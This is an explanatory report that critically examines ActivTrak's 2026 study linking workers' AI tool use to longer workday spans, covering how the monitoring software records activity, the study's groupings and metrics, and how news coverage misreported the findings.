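# ActivTrak's 2026 study of AI use and the length of the working day

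## What did ActivTrak report, and where do its data come from?

ActivTrak is an American company that sells software for monitoring work computers. On 29 October 2026 it published a release, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), with an analysis of the working days of 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies. The working days of people who used AI tools averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours from first to last recorded activity, compared with 7.6 hours for people who did not. The records ran from 1 April to 25 September 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). News outlets in at least five countries reported the findings in November.

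A knowledge worker is someone whose job is mainly handling information, such as a software engineer, an accountant or an operations manager. Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, produce text, computer code or images in response to a request. Some people use them in a browser tab, and others use them within a program they already work in, such as Word or Google Docs.

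ActivTrak compared people who already used AI with people who did not, rather than running an experiment that gave AI to only some workers. Its figures therefore show that AI use is associated with long days, but they do not establish the cause.

### The company and its Productivity Lab

ActivTrak sells its software to employers. It says it has more than 9,500 customers, with about a million workers in 23 industries. It markets the software to executives and to heads of operations, IT, finance and human resources. They can use it to see which programs staff spend their time in, whether people keep to their schedules and to office-attendance rules, and how many people a team needs. The company calls this "work intelligence". Wilkins (2026) calls ActivTrak a "workplace surveillance company" in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, an article for the technology site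 Futurism. ActivTrak rejects the comparison with "big brother" and encourages employers to be open with staff about the software.

The Productivity Lab, which produced the October analysis, is ActivTrak's research arm. The company launched it after the shift to remote work and said at the time that it would draw on data from ActivTrak's customers and some outside sources. The Lab is connected to the sales side of the company through its head, Gabriela Mauch, who is also Chief Customer Officer, a job that ActivTrak's *Productivity Lab* page describes as covering "customer value, expansion and growth". ActivTrak also sells the Lab's data back to employers as a benchmarking service that compares their teams with similar teams elsewhere.

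ActivTrak also sells tools for measuring AI use, so it has a direct commercial interest in the subject of the study. Its AI Insights product shows managers which AI tools their staff use and whether the employer has approved them, sorts staff into stages of AI "maturity", and tries to connect AI use with productivity and cost. On the product's sales page, *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work*, ActivTrak tells employers that most organisations can see AI use but few can measure whether it improves performance.

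ActivTrak uses the Lab's research in that pitch. The launch announcement for AI Insights, carried in TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak Launches AI Insights for Measuring AI Adoption and Productivity Impact*, cited a Lab finding that the average organisation went from two AI tools in 2023 to seven by 2025. Another marketing page, ActivTrak's *AI changes work. Measure the impact*, cites the Lab's survey of 163,638 employees' computer records alongside the claim that most leaders "can't see the impact" of AI.

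It is less clear in which direction this interest would bias the results. ActivTrak has no obvious reason to want AI users to have long days. But it benefits from any finding that managers can learn little from AI use alone, because a manager who believes that has a reason to buy something that measures more. The October finding fits this description, as do the Lab's previous release, ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026), and Mauch's advice to employers in October to treat AI use as a means to measurable gains.

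ActivTrak's commercial interest matters more for which comparisons the Lab chose to publish and how it worded them than for the hours themselves, which computer clocks recorded. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the underlying data are proprietary.

The study also includes only people whose employers had bought monitoring software, and such employers may manage people differently from others. Many of the staff presumably knew about the software. People who know that their employer records keyboard activity may behave differently, and there is no way to tell from the data how much.

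The sample is also small by the Lab's own standards. *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* (Williams, 2026), published on the trade site IT Brief, reports that the Lab's annual study in March covered 1,111 organisations. That study averaged roughly 147 people per organisation, while the October study averaged about 20. The Lab must have narrowed the pool somehow, perhaps to certain jobs or to people with complete records. The most detailed press account, *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026), also on IT Brief, gives no selection criteria.

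### What the software records

The study uses activity data, which are records of which applications and websites are in use on a work computer, and when. ActivTrak collects them through a small program, called an Agent, that employers have installed on staff computers. The Agent runs in the background and registers mouse movements, clicks and key presses in the active window. For each activity, ActivTrak stores the name of the program in use, a short description, the time the user began and how long they stayed. Employers on certain plans can also collect window titles and full web addresses, and a paid add-on takes screenshots when an alarm triggers them. The company says it does not use cameras or log keystrokes (the Agent registers that someone is typing, but not what they type).

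The software then sorts the time by type of application. Productive time is time in applications and websites that the employer or ActivTrak has classed as work. ActivTrak's definition includes attending a virtual meeting or reading an industry report, as well as hands-on work. Social media, entertainment and online shopping count as unproductive, and anything not yet classified is labelled undefined.

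The software also tracks whether anyone is using the keyboard or mouse. By default, it switches from recording time as "active" to recording it as "passive" after two minutes without a key press or mouse movement. ActivTrak gives the example of a worker whose employer allows five minutes of passive time after that. Recording stops seven minutes after her last input and resumes only when she uses the mouse or keyboard again.

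ActivTrak counts time as "active" when someone is using a keyboard, whether or not they are working. The company says that checking social media during a break counts as active time.

People answering a survey about their working hours rely on memory, and may shade their answers towards what sounds diligent or what their employer wants to hear. The Agent's activity data have neither problem. But a survey can cover things that an application log doesn't record, such as what employers expect. In October 2026 Hubstaff, which sells its own time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. Among those who used AI, 46% said their employers expected them to handle more after they started using it, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026).

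Workers' answers and the Agent's records can also seem to conflict when both are correct. *Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes* (Royle, 2026), a Fortune article, reported research by the video-call company Zoom in which workers were saving 30 minutes a day through AI. A worker who says this is comparing the day with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, while the Agent records only the actual day. A person can save half an hour on a presentation and still have a nine-hour day.

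### What the records leave out

ActivTrak's software misses most work done away from the keyboard. It registers no input while someone takes a call on a mobile phone, reads a contract on paper, talks to a colleague in a corridor or thinks at a whiteboard. ActivTrak acknowledges in its glossary that a person may show up as inactive because they are working offline. If the employer has switched on a feature for offline meetings, the software can fill a gap with a meeting from the person's calendar, but it can't do this for an unplanned phone call, which has no calendar entry.

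Gaps in the middle of the day do not affect the headline figure, because a workday span includes breaks anyway, but work missed at the start or end of the day shortens the recorded span. If a saleswoman phones clients from eight o'clock and opens her laptop at nine, the software records her day as beginning at nine. People who use AI probably do more of their work on a computer than people who do not, so the software would capture more of their real working day, and some of the difference in spans could come from the recording alone. Sugue's account does not rule this out or show how large the effect might be.

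The data on AI use have a similar gap. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a personal phone leaves no record on their work computer, so ActivTrak could count them as a non-user.

Employers can also set tracking schedules that stop ActivTrak's Agent from recording outside an employee's working hours. When they do, the data omit after-hours work and make the day look shorter than it was. Sugue does not say whether the Lab excluded these companies, which matters for any claim about late work.

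The largest omission from the data is what people got done. Time counts as productive based on the application being used, so an hour in a spreadsheet counts whether the resulting forecast was sound or useless. The October figures therefore cannot show whether AI users got more done in their longer days, did the same work more slowly, or did it better.

### How the story travelled

In the summary attached to the release, ActivTrak describes how AI use "relates to" the length of the workday, which is all that a comparison of this kind can support. But Mauch made a causal claim in the same release, saying that the research shows AI "contributes to longer workdays, more application switching and shorter focus sessions".

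Bloomberg covered the study in a newsletter on 2 November, with the words "AI is making employees work longer days" in its web address. The next day, Gil (2026) covered it for the technology site Gizmodo in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, and much of the later coverage is based on that article. Gil wrote that people who already worked long hours might be more likely to take up AI, and also gave two explanations in which AI itself adds to the work. Tech Times UK stated on 4 November that the analysis does not establish that AI use causes longer hours. It was also unusual in pointing out that the span of a working day is not the same as hours of active work.

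Some other coverage presented the link as causal. The Hungarian site PCWPlus introduced its story, *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*, with the claim that AI lengthens working days instead of shortening them. Sugue's article of 14 November has a causal headline, though its text mostly uses "linked to" and "can have".

Wilkins made the strongest causal claim, writing on 8 November that the push to automate labour was "backfiring" and that workers whose employers had forced AI on them were becoming less efficient over time. ActivTrak's figures cannot support the claim about efficiency, because they do not measure output and they compare different groups of people rather than tracking the same people over time.

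A less obvious error was to treat the span as time worked, when it also includes lunch, the school run and anything else between the first and last use of the keyboard. In the headline of *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'*, for the technology site TechRadar, Moore (2026) described people as "working up to 90 minutes extra every day", and Gil's headline does much the same.

The figures also changed as outlets drew on one another. "Up to 90 minutes" is the difference between 7.6 hours and the top of the AI users' range, 9.1 hours; at the bottom of the range, the difference is 48 minutes. The Village Україна's *Люди, які користуються ШІ на роботі, працюють до 90 хвилин довше щодня* (2026), a Ukrainian report that credits Gizmodo, kept the "up to". Wilkins, who also credits Gizmodo, kept it too, but attributed the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy AI users alone and called the span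 an "active workday". A day later, a second Ukrainian site published *ШІ не звільняє від роботи, а додає її* (2026), which credits Futurism. It repeated both of Wilkins's mistakes and also wrongly said that office workers who use AI now worked 90 minutes longer on average.

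## How did the study measure AI use and working time?

ActivTrak's Productivity Lab measured from each person's computer how long they used AI and how long their working day lasted. It sorted 9,140 people into four groups by time spent using AI, then compared the groups' working days.

### The four groups

Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI tools, in at least five sessions. Regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes and light users less than 10, according to Sugue. Non-users had no recorded use of generative AI.

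A session is roughly one visit to an AI tool. ActivTrak's glossary for its AI Insights product gives the example of a woman who opens Copilot in the morning to draft a report, returns to it after lunch and uses it once more in the afternoon, which counts as three sessions. The glossary doesn't specify a minimum break between sessions, so it is hard to tell whether switching between a document and ChatGPT all morning counts as one session or many.

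The published thresholds also don't cover everyone. Someone who uses AI for 50 minutes in three sessions is over the limit for regular users but has too few sessions to be a heavy user. The Lab may have counted such people as regular users or left them out. ActivTrak's AI Insights product does classify them, using how regularly they use AI, how many sessions they have and what share of their productive time they spend on it. Under ActivTrak's guide to the product, a person who uses AI every day for more than 10% of productive time, but in five sessions or fewer, is in the middle stage if at least half of that use is in separate AI tools. But the study's groups are based on minutes rather than percentages, so the guide doesn't show how the Lab handled these people.

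It is also unclear whether the Lab classified each person once, by their average over the six months, or separately each day. Tech Times UK and Sugue both give the thresholds as daily amounts but don't say which method the Lab used. An average seems more likely because AI Insights divides a person's total AI minutes by the number of days they were active, so 900 minutes over 20 active days is 45 minutes a day.

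It could matter a good deal whether the Lab sorted people by their average AI use or sorted each day separately. A consultant who uses AI for two hours every Monday and never on other days averages 24 minutes a day. Sorted by average, she is a regular user, and all her working days count towards that group. Sorted day by day, she would probably be a heavy user on Mondays and a non-user on other days. The 7.6 hours reported for non-users would then describe days without AI, including many worked by people who use it often. Averaging has a drawback too, because if someone first tried AI in August, four months of AI-free days would count towards one of the user groups.

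Under either method, a threshold in minutes is easier to reach in a long day than in a short one, and this alone could produce some of the gap in hours.

### Span, productive time and after-hours work

The study measures the workday span from the first to the last recorded activity. Productive time includes only time spent on applications and websites classed as work. On weekdays, after-hours work is any productive screen time outside the person's scheduled hours.

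These measures can differ widely for the same working day. An imaginary accountant, scheduled to work from nine to five, opens her laptop at 8:40 and reads email until nine. She works on a spreadsheet until 12:30, goes out for lunch, and returns at 1:15. In the afternoon she shops for shoes online for 20 minutes and spends the rest of the time on a client's accounts, and she shuts the laptop at five. At 8:30 in the evening she opens it again and spends ten minutes answering a client's email.

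Her figures for the day are below, with and without the evening email. They leave out the few idle minutes that the software counts at the start of lunch before it stops recording.

| Measure | With the evening email | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Workday span | 12 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Productive time | 7 hours 25 minutes | 7 hours 15 minutes |
| After-hours work | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |

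Spending ten minutes on the email added 3 hours 40 minutes to her span. If she answers one email like this a week, her average weekday span rises by 44 minutes, nearly the whole difference between non-users and the bottom of the AI users' range. The span is a reasonable measure of how far work spreads across the day, but a poor measure of how much work someone did.

After-hours work is closer to what most people mean by overtime, but measuring it requires an accurate schedule for each person. If a company's official hours are nine to five, an engineer who works from eleven to seven does two hours of "after-hours" work every day, even though she works no longer than her colleagues. Sugue does not report where the Lab got people's schedules or how it handled people without one. If software engineers use more AI and work later than other staff, out-of-date schedules would make AI use look like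 a cause of evening work.

### The weekend rule

The Lab used a different rule for weekends, when it counted only periods of productive screen time shorter than two hours as after-hours work. It reasoned that a longer period could be part of someone's normal schedule.

Some people work on Saturdays as part of their normal week, so counting a support analyst's Saturday shift as overtime would be wrong. But a cut-off by length doesn't distinguish that shift from the Saturday a lawyer gives up to finish a contract. If the lawyer works for 1 hour 55 minutes, all of it counts as after-hours work, but if she works for five hours, none of it does.

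The rule probably excludes a lot of weekend work. In its annual report, published in March, ActivTrak (2026) put average productive time in 2025 at 4 hours 37 minutes on Saturdays and 3 hours 58 minutes on Sundays, both well over the limit. Those averages presumably cover only people who worked that day.

If heavy AI users work long weekends more often than non-users, the Lab's figures understate the difference in after-hours work between them, and if non-users do so more often, the figures overstate it. It is also unclear whether two 90-minute stints on one Saturday count as three hours of after-hours work or, because they add up to more than two hours, as none. The press accounts also leave it unclear whether weekend days are included in the average span. If they are, twenty minutes of email on a Sunday would count as a very short working day and lower the person's average.

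### How the software detects AI use

The use of separate AI tools is easy to measure. ActivTrak's software detects when someone has ChatGPT or Claude open in the active window and counts the minutes. AI Insights counts such a tool if it is classed as productive and belongs to a category that the employer has chosen to treat as AI, so the tools counted can differ between companies. The Lab may have used its own list instead. According to ActivTrak's *Release Notes* (2026), AI Insights only became available on 29 May, two months into the study period, and only to selected accounts.

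ActivTrak has had some form of automatic detection since November 2023, when it announced that its platform could recognise AI tools and websites (ActivTrak, 2023). In the version of the announcement carried by MarTech Series, *ActivTrak Introduces New Capability to Measure AI Usage Trends*, the company said the software identified more than 90% of them correctly. That percentage refers to tools, so it is a poor guide to the share of people's AI use that the software detects. Missing an obscure tool would make little difference to that share, because ChatGPT accounts for so much of the total. In the March report, people spent 27 times as many hours in ChatGPT as in the next most used tool.

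The software also sometimes can't detect which website is open. ActivTrak's support pages list full-screen mode, pop-ups over the address bar and privacy-focused browsers among the causes. In Firefox on a Mac, the software captures web addresses only if the user has switched on an extension. Someone who used ChatGPT there every day without the extension could appear in the study as a non-user.

AI built into other programs is harder to detect, and it is unclear whether, or how, the October study did so. ActivTrak's tool for detecting AI use within ordinary websites, such as Gemini in Google Docs or Copilot in Microsoft 365, went live on 12 November 2026, two weeks after the Lab published the study and seven weeks after its data ended. Releasebot's *ActivTrak Release Notes* (2026), a reprint of the company's product announcements, includes ActivTrak's explanation for adding the tool: a team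 that drafted text with Gemini inside Google Docs "didn't show up as AI users before", because Google Docs is not an AI tool. The new feature works only on Windows and on a list of supported websites, so it would not cover an assistant inside a desktop code editor.

Yet the October study compares people who used embedded AI with people who used AI in a browser, so the Lab must have had some other way of identifying embedded use. It may have treated certain whole programs as AI tools, or it may have had an early version of the new detector. The May release notes already list whether a person's AI use is mainly standalone or embedded as one of the signals for sorting users, which suggests that the company could detect embedded use by then, or at least planned to.

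Treating whole programs as AI tools would make measurements of AI use in code editors inaccurate. Cursor, the second most used AI tool in the March report, is a code editor with AI built in. If the software counts all time in Cursor as AI use, it would record six hours of AI use for an engineer who typed code by hand there for six hours, but no AI use for an engineer who relied on an AI assistant all day in an editor that ActivTrak doesn't class as an AI tool.

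The study's measures probably miss most of the work done by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. If an engineer sets an agent to work on a bug and goes to lunch, the software soon stops recording because she isn't using the keyboard or mouse, so the agent's hour of work should add almost nothing to her AI minutes. ActivTrak's scale of AI "maturity" has two upper stages for people who mainly manage agents, but ActivTrak says its product does not measure these stages yet. By 2026, agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so some of the most intensive users of AI may have had few recorded AI minutes.

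The software also couldn't identify what people used AI for, so half an hour planning a holiday in ChatGPT presumably counted the same as half an hour drafting a contract. ActivTrak plans to start collecting this data in December 2026, with a feature that sorts people's requests by type of work and labels personal ones as "Non-Business".

### What wrong detection would do to the groups

If the software misses AI use more or less at random, some AI users are counted as non-users, and the study understates the difference between the two groups. Suppose a fifth of the recorded non-users in fact used AI and averaged 8.6 hours a day. For all the recorded non-users to average 7.6 hours, the true non-users would have to average 7.35. The real gap between them and AI users would then be 15 minutes wider than the published one.

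But the errors are unlikely to be random. The software is more likely to miss people who use AI within Word or Google Docs than people who use it in a browser tab, and these may be people in different jobs with different hours. And if all time in an AI-equipped editor counts as AI use, people who write code for long hours will be classed as heavy users because of those hours, and the gap will look larger than it is. It is hard to guess which error is bigger without knowing how the Lab identified embedded AI.

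### The sample

The study's average of about 20 people per company is also far below the average of about 120 in the Lab's July dataset. Altemus (2026), in *Moving Beyond the Hype*, an article on ActivTrak's blog, reported that the July dataset covered 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations. The October study had nearly half as many companies but only about a thirteenth as many people.

So the Lab either chose much smaller companies or included only some of the staff at each one. The second seems more likely, because the study covers only knowledge workers and gives separate results for software engineers and operations managers. The Lab needed job titles to separate those results, and it may have kept only people whose employers had entered their titles. It may also have used only companies that were trying out AI Insights. Sugue and Tech Times UK don't report the selection criteria or whether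 a few large companies supplied most of the people.

Both accounts also omit the sizes of the four groups. In the March report's data for 2023 to 2025, 80% of employees used AI tools, and 57% of those users spent less than 1% of their working hours in them. One per cent of an eight-hour day is about five minutes, which would make someone a light user in the October study. Light users may therefore be the largest group, though AI use was growing quickly and the October sample may not resemble the earlier one.

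The accounts also do not give the mix of jobs in each group. If engineers make up much of the heavy-user group and administrators much of the non-user group, comparing the two groups partly means comparing engineers with administrators.

Part-time staff could matter even more. A person who works from nine to five has a span of eight hours, including lunch, so the non-users' average of 7.6 hours is short for a full-time office job. A small share of part-timers could bring the average down that far. In a hypothetical example, four-fifths of the non-users work full time and average 8.4 hours, the same as the AI users with the shortest days, while the other fifth work part time and average 4.4 hours. The group's average is then 7.6 hours. It is unclear from either account whether the Lab excluded part-timers.

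Neither gives margins of error, but chance is probably not the main concern with the headline result. If people's average spans have a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, the standard error of a group's average is 1.5 hours divided by the square root of the group's size, or about 4 minutes for a group of 500 and 13 minutes for a group of 50.

The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because people at the same company tend to keep similar hours. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per company and *ρ* is the correlation between colleagues. With 20 people per company and a correlation of 0.1, the 9,140 people would give about as much information as 3,200 chosen independently. A gap of 48 minutes would still be much larger than the uncertainty unless one of the groups was very small. The separate results for software engineers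 and operations managers are less certain, because they could be based on a thousand people or on thirty.

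## How much longer were AI users' days, and how much of the extra time fell after hours?

AI users' working days averaged between 8.4 and 9.1 hours, 48 to 90 minutes longer than the non-users' average of 7.6 hours. The gap in after-hours work was much smaller, with heavy AI users doing 18 minutes more a day than non-users.

All three averages are rounded to a tenth of an hour, or six minutes, so each end of the gap could be off by up to six minutes. "Up to 90 minutes" compares averages, so it isn't a limit for any individual. Many AI users must have had days more than 90 minutes longer than the average non-user's, while many others had days shorter than the average non-user's.

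### Which group had the longest days?

The study had three groups of AI users, and the range presumably runs from the group with the shortest average day to the group with the longest. If so, "up to 90" applies to only one group. Gil, Sugue and Tech Times UK all give the range for AI users as a whole, and ActivTrak also refers to "AI users" in its headline. None of them says which group averaged 9.1 hours.

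The 90 extra minutes may not belong to the heavy users. Wilkins seems to have assumed they do, and gives heavy users the whole range. But a single group has one average, so a range for heavy users would make sense only if the Lab had divided them further, for instance by job. Gil and Tech Times UK both report heavy users' after-hours work soon after the range, which may lead readers to combine the two. They might subtract 18 from 90 and conclude that heavy users worked 72 extra minutes during normal hours, which would be wrong if the 90 minutes belonged to a different group.

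The average length of AI users' days also depends on which groups worked longer. Suppose that 60% of AI users were light users, 30% regular and 10% heavy. If light users averaged 8.4 hours, regular users 8.7 and heavy users 9.1, the average AI user's day would be 58 minutes longer than a non-user's. If the light and heavy users' averages were swapped, it would be 79 minutes longer.

### A longer day is not the same amount of extra work

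The October release's headline, unlike Gil's and Moore's, accurately says that AI users "have workdays" up to 90 minutes longer. Even Tech Times UK, which is cautious about spans, opens by suggesting that AI users could be spending up to 90 minutes longer "on the job".

A workday's span includes breaks, so it can grow without any increase in work, or shrink while work increases. In its annual report in March, ActivTrak found that the average workday had become 2% shorter, while productive time had risen by 5%, to 6 hours 36 minutes.

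In an article on the March report, Altemus looked at where people worked, using data on 130,177 employees at 401 companies. Those who split a day between home and the office had the longest workdays of any group but the least productive time. Travel between the two probably explains part of this, since a midday commute falls inside the span while a commute before the first email does not. If AI users split their days this way more often than non-users, their spans would be longer for a reason unrelated to workload.

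The October coverage doesn't include productive time for the four groups, which would best show how much more AI users worked. The Lab's July analysis did compare productive time, in a different and much larger sample. Altemus reported 6 hours 34 minutes a day for AI users and 6 hours 17 minutes for non-users, a difference of 17 minutes. If the October sample had the same difference, productive time would account for between a fifth and a third of the extra span. The rest would be breaks, idle time and computer use that ActivTrak doesn't class as work.

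### The extra 18 minutes

After-hours work is a better guide to extra work than the span, because it includes only productive screen time. Heavy users' 18 additional minutes a day add up to an hour and a half over a five-day week. They may not have worked more in total, though, since they could have done less during scheduled hours.

According to Tech Times UK, 32.3% of heavy users' workday fell outside scheduled hours, compared with 31.9% for non-users, so the extra minutes don't mean that heavy users had moved their work into the evening. When the day gets longer and the share stays the same, after-hours minutes still rise. If the percentages are shares of the span, the longer day accounts for about 16 of the 18 extra after-hours minutes, and the slightly higher share for the other two.

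"After hours" includes early starts and short weekend stints as well as evening work. The press accounts don't give separate figures for each.

Wilkins wrote that heavy users are "having to spend extra billable time working after hours". ActivTrak's software doesn't record whether a client paid for the time or whether a manager asked for it. Some of these people may have taken a long lunch and chosen to catch up later.

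### Do the after-hours figures fit the spans?

The published figures allow an estimate of how long heavy users' days were, but the result depends on what the percentages are shares of. Tech Times UK describes them as a proportion of the workday, so the obvious first choice is the workday span.

Non-users had an average span of 7.6 hours, and 31.9% of that is about 2 hours 25 minutes. Adding 18 minutes gives heavy users about 2 hours 43 minutes of after-hours work. For this to be 32.3% of their day, the day must be about 8.4 hours long. Longer days would produce a bigger difference in after-hours work than the Lab reported:

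| If heavy users' average span was | They would do this much more after-hours work than non-users |
|---|---|
| 8.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| 9.1 hours | 31 minutes |

Rounding can't explain the mismatch at 9.1 hours, because even allowing for rounding in all the published figures, the heavy users' day could only be about 8.3 to 8.5 hours.

On this reading, heavy users had the shortest days of the three groups of AI users, and regular or light users worked the extra 90 minutes. That would make it harder to blame AI for the longer days. Light users spend less than ten minutes a day on AI, and it is hard to see how so little use could add 90 minutes to their day. If regular users worked the 9.1-hour days instead, the length of the day would still not rise steadily with AI use.

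But the percentages may instead be shares of total productive time, since the Lab defines after-hours work as a kind of productive time. In that case, heavy users' average span could be 9.1 hours after all.

In either case, the total the Lab divided by must have been about 50 minutes longer for heavy users than for non-users. Because both shares are close to 32%, 18 extra minutes after hours imply roughly three times as many extra minutes overall, less a few minutes for the small difference between the shares. If the Lab divided by the span, heavy users' days were about 50 minutes longer, with an unknown amount of that spent on breaks. If it divided by productive time, they did about 50 minutes more recorded work a day, a much more striking result than anything in the headlines. That would also be about three times the difference Altemus reported in July, though that figure covered all AI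 users, not just heavy ones.

This calculation assumes that the Lab added up each group's hours before working out the percentages. If it instead averaged each person's percentage, the calculation may not hold exactly. For example, if one person works 5 hours of a 10-hour day after hours and another works 36 minutes of a 6-hour day after hours, their shares of 50% and 10% average 30%, but together they worked 35% of their time after hours.

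The span seems slightly more likely, because it matches Tech Times UK's wording and gives a heavy-user day of 8.4 hours, the bottom of the published range. But this inference rests on a few rounded numbers, and the match could be a coincidence. The average span for each group would show whether it is correct.

### Why did non-users do a third of their work "after hours"?

The strangest after-hours figure is the 31.9% for people who don't use AI. If it is a share of the span of the working day, the average non-user works 2 hours 25 minutes a day outside scheduled hours. If it is a share of productive time, and non-users had the same productive time as in the July data, the average is two hours.

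That much overtime is hard to fit into such a short day. Someone with a nine-to-five schedule who worked an average non-user's day in one stretch could do 2 hours 25 minutes outside the schedule by working from 6:35 a.m. to 2:11 p.m. or from 11:49 a.m. to 7:25 p.m. Those hours suit someone on a different schedule better than someone working overtime. If she instead worked from nine to five and logged on again from eight to ten, her span would be 13 hours. The group could still average 7.6 hours if a few non-users had days like that, but not if most did.

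Earlier ActivTrak data also suggest that a third is too high for the share of work done outside working hours. When it announced its 2025 *State of the Workplace* report, which covered 218,900 employees at 777 companies, ActivTrak said the average workday ran from about 8 a.m. to 4:39 p.m. Only the first hour of that day, or about 12% of it, falls outside a nine-to-five schedule. The true share would be higher, because some people start at six or finish at eight, but a third is nearly three times 12%. ActivTrak also said that 70% of employees had "healthy work patterns", which seems inconsistent with people doing a third of their work outside working hours.

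Wrong schedules are the most likely explanation. Some may be out of date, and others could be set to the wrong time zone. If a New York company's schedule ran from nine to five in New York time, and an employee in California worked from nine to five locally, three of her eight hours, or 37.5%, would count as after-hours work. Another possible explanation is that some people had no schedule. If the Lab counted everything they did as after-hours work, and everyone else did 12% of their work outside their schedule, people without a schedule would need to be only about 23% of the group to bring the average up to 31.9%.

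The Lab's weekend rule may also contribute, depending on how the Lab calculated the average. Suppose a man works seven hours every weekday, 20% of it outside his schedule, and spends an hour on email on Saturday, all of which counts as after-hours work. Over the whole week, he does 22% of his work after hours. But if the Lab calculated a percentage for each day and then averaged the six days, his figure would be 33%, because the hour on Saturday would count as much as a full day's work.

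Some of the third must be real, because plenty of people answer email at night. But if much of it comes from wrong schedules, the comparison between heavy users and non-users is less informative than it looks. Suppose wrong schedules add 25 percentage points to the share in both groups, and the shares are of the span. The error would then account for about 12 of heavy users' 18 extra minutes, because their days are longer, and only five or six minutes would be genuine.

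The error could also hide a real difference. If wrong schedules added 28 percentage points for non-users, perhaps because more of them work shifts, but only 20 for heavy users, the true after-hours shares would be 3.9% and 12.3%. Heavy users would then do about an hour of real after-hours work a day, and non-users about 18 minutes. So the nearly equal shares are evidence against a shift towards evening work only if schedules were about equally accurate in both groups. Measuring each group's work after a fixed local time, such as 7 p.m., would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on schedules.

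## Do AI users switch applications more and concentrate for shorter stretches?

Sugue reports that heavy AI users switched applications slightly more often than non-users, at 1.1 times an hour compared with 0.95. Their focus sessions, which the software records as uninterrupted work, averaged 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 minutes for light users. Sugue also reports that formal meetings took up 3% of heavy users' work time and 5% of non-users'.

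The difference in switching is small. If the Lab calculated the switching rate by dividing switches by the workday span, non-users made about seven switches in their 7.6-hour day, and a heavy user with an 8.4-hour day would make about nine. Slightly more than half of the difference comes from the higher rate, and the rest from the longer day.

The difference in meeting time is also small, about eight minutes for someone who works six and a half hours. Heavy users may simply be more likely to have jobs with few meetings. The difference also seems to conflict with ActivTrak's annual report for 2025, which found that AI users spent 17 more minutes a day on collaboration than non-users, according to HRTech Cube's *Workers Boost Productivity with Shorter, Efficient Days*. But ActivTrak counts chat and messaging as collaboration, so AI users could be meeting less and messaging more.

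### The missing figure for non-users

Testing Mauch's statement that AI contributes to shorter focus sessions requires a comparison with people who don't use AI. Sugue, Tech Times UK and Gil compare heavy users' focus sessions only with those of light users. Wilkins wrote that heavy users' work was interrupted more often than that of "light- or non-AI users", which probably combines the focus and switching results.

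Non-users' average focus session could be longer or shorter than either published figure. If it was 55 minutes, focus sessions would be shorter in the groups that used more AI. If it was 38 minutes, heavy users would concentrate for as long as non-users, and only light users would differ.

ActivTrak's earlier data suggest indirectly that non-users have longer focus sessions than AI users. HRTech Cube reports that AI users had 27 minutes less focus time a day than non-users in the 2025 report, and in the March 2026 report AI users' focus time had fallen while non-users' had barely changed. These are daily totals, though, and someone with less focus time in a day can still have longer sessions.

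### What counts as a switch?

ActivTrak's support pages define switching in more than one way. The *Glossary* for its customisable reports defines an "attention shift" as a move from one application or task to another, such as from email to a document. The *Insights Data Glossary* counts an attention shift only when someone uses more than a set number of applications or websites within one minute. The default limit is two, so going from email to PowerPoint to Slack within a minute is a shift. Employers can change the limit.

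The strict rule would miss much of the switching that comes with AI use. Suppose a lawyer copies a clause from Word into ChatGPT, reads the answer and returns to Word within a minute. That wouldn't count, because she has used only two applications, which appears to be within the limit. It wouldn't count if she spent five minutes in ChatGPT before going back, either.

The same glossary defines a focus session as the average time someone works without multitasking or collaboration. ActivTrak counts up to three minutes after each attention shift as multitasking and calls this "attention residue", a term for thoughts about one task that linger after a person has moved to another. ActivTrak's *Glossary* of time measurements defines focused time more simply, as uninterrupted work in a single application.

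Neither Sugue nor Tech Times UK says which definitions the Lab used in October or whether it applied the same limits to all 467 companies.

### Why are there so few switches?

The October figures can't include every move between applications. At 1.1 switches an hour, an 8.4-hour day would have only about nine. Heavy users had at least five AI sessions a day, and someone who opens a separate AI tool five times and goes back to work each time makes at least ten switches. Hubstaff's tracking data, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, show that employees used an average of 18 apps a day, which takes at least 17 switches.

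Even ActivTrak's strict rule seems to produce higher numbers than the Lab reported in October. ActivTrak's March report put multitasking at 1 hour 33 minutes a day in 2025. If each attention shift adds at most three minutes, that total requires at least 31 shifts a day, or about 3.5 an hour over the average workday of 8 hours 44 minutes. The glossary for customisable reports gives an example of a team averaging 26 shifts a day, or about three an hour. The Lab may therefore have used a third definition in October, perhaps one that counts only longer departures from a person's main work.

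The March report also quotes a much larger number from Microsoft, which found that employees are interrupted 275 times a day, or every two minutes. Microsoft counted meetings, emails and notifications, whether or not people stopped work to look at them. If an accountant receives ten emails while working on a spreadsheet, Microsoft counts ten interruptions, even if she never switches applications. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. But Microsoft also describes "constant app switching" at around 11 a.m., when messages and meetings pile up, and that is hard to reconcile with one switch an hour.

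### Why are the focus sessions so long?

The October study's focus figures are much higher than those in ActivTrak's March report. In the March report, the average focus session in 2025 lasted 13 minutes 7 seconds. Heavy AI users in the October study averaged nearly three times that, and light users nearly four times.

The October focus sessions are even longer than the March report's "productive sessions", which averaged 27 minutes 30 seconds. Focus sessions should be shorter, because a productive session ends when someone turns to something that isn't work, while a focus session can also end when they switch between work programs or join a meeting.

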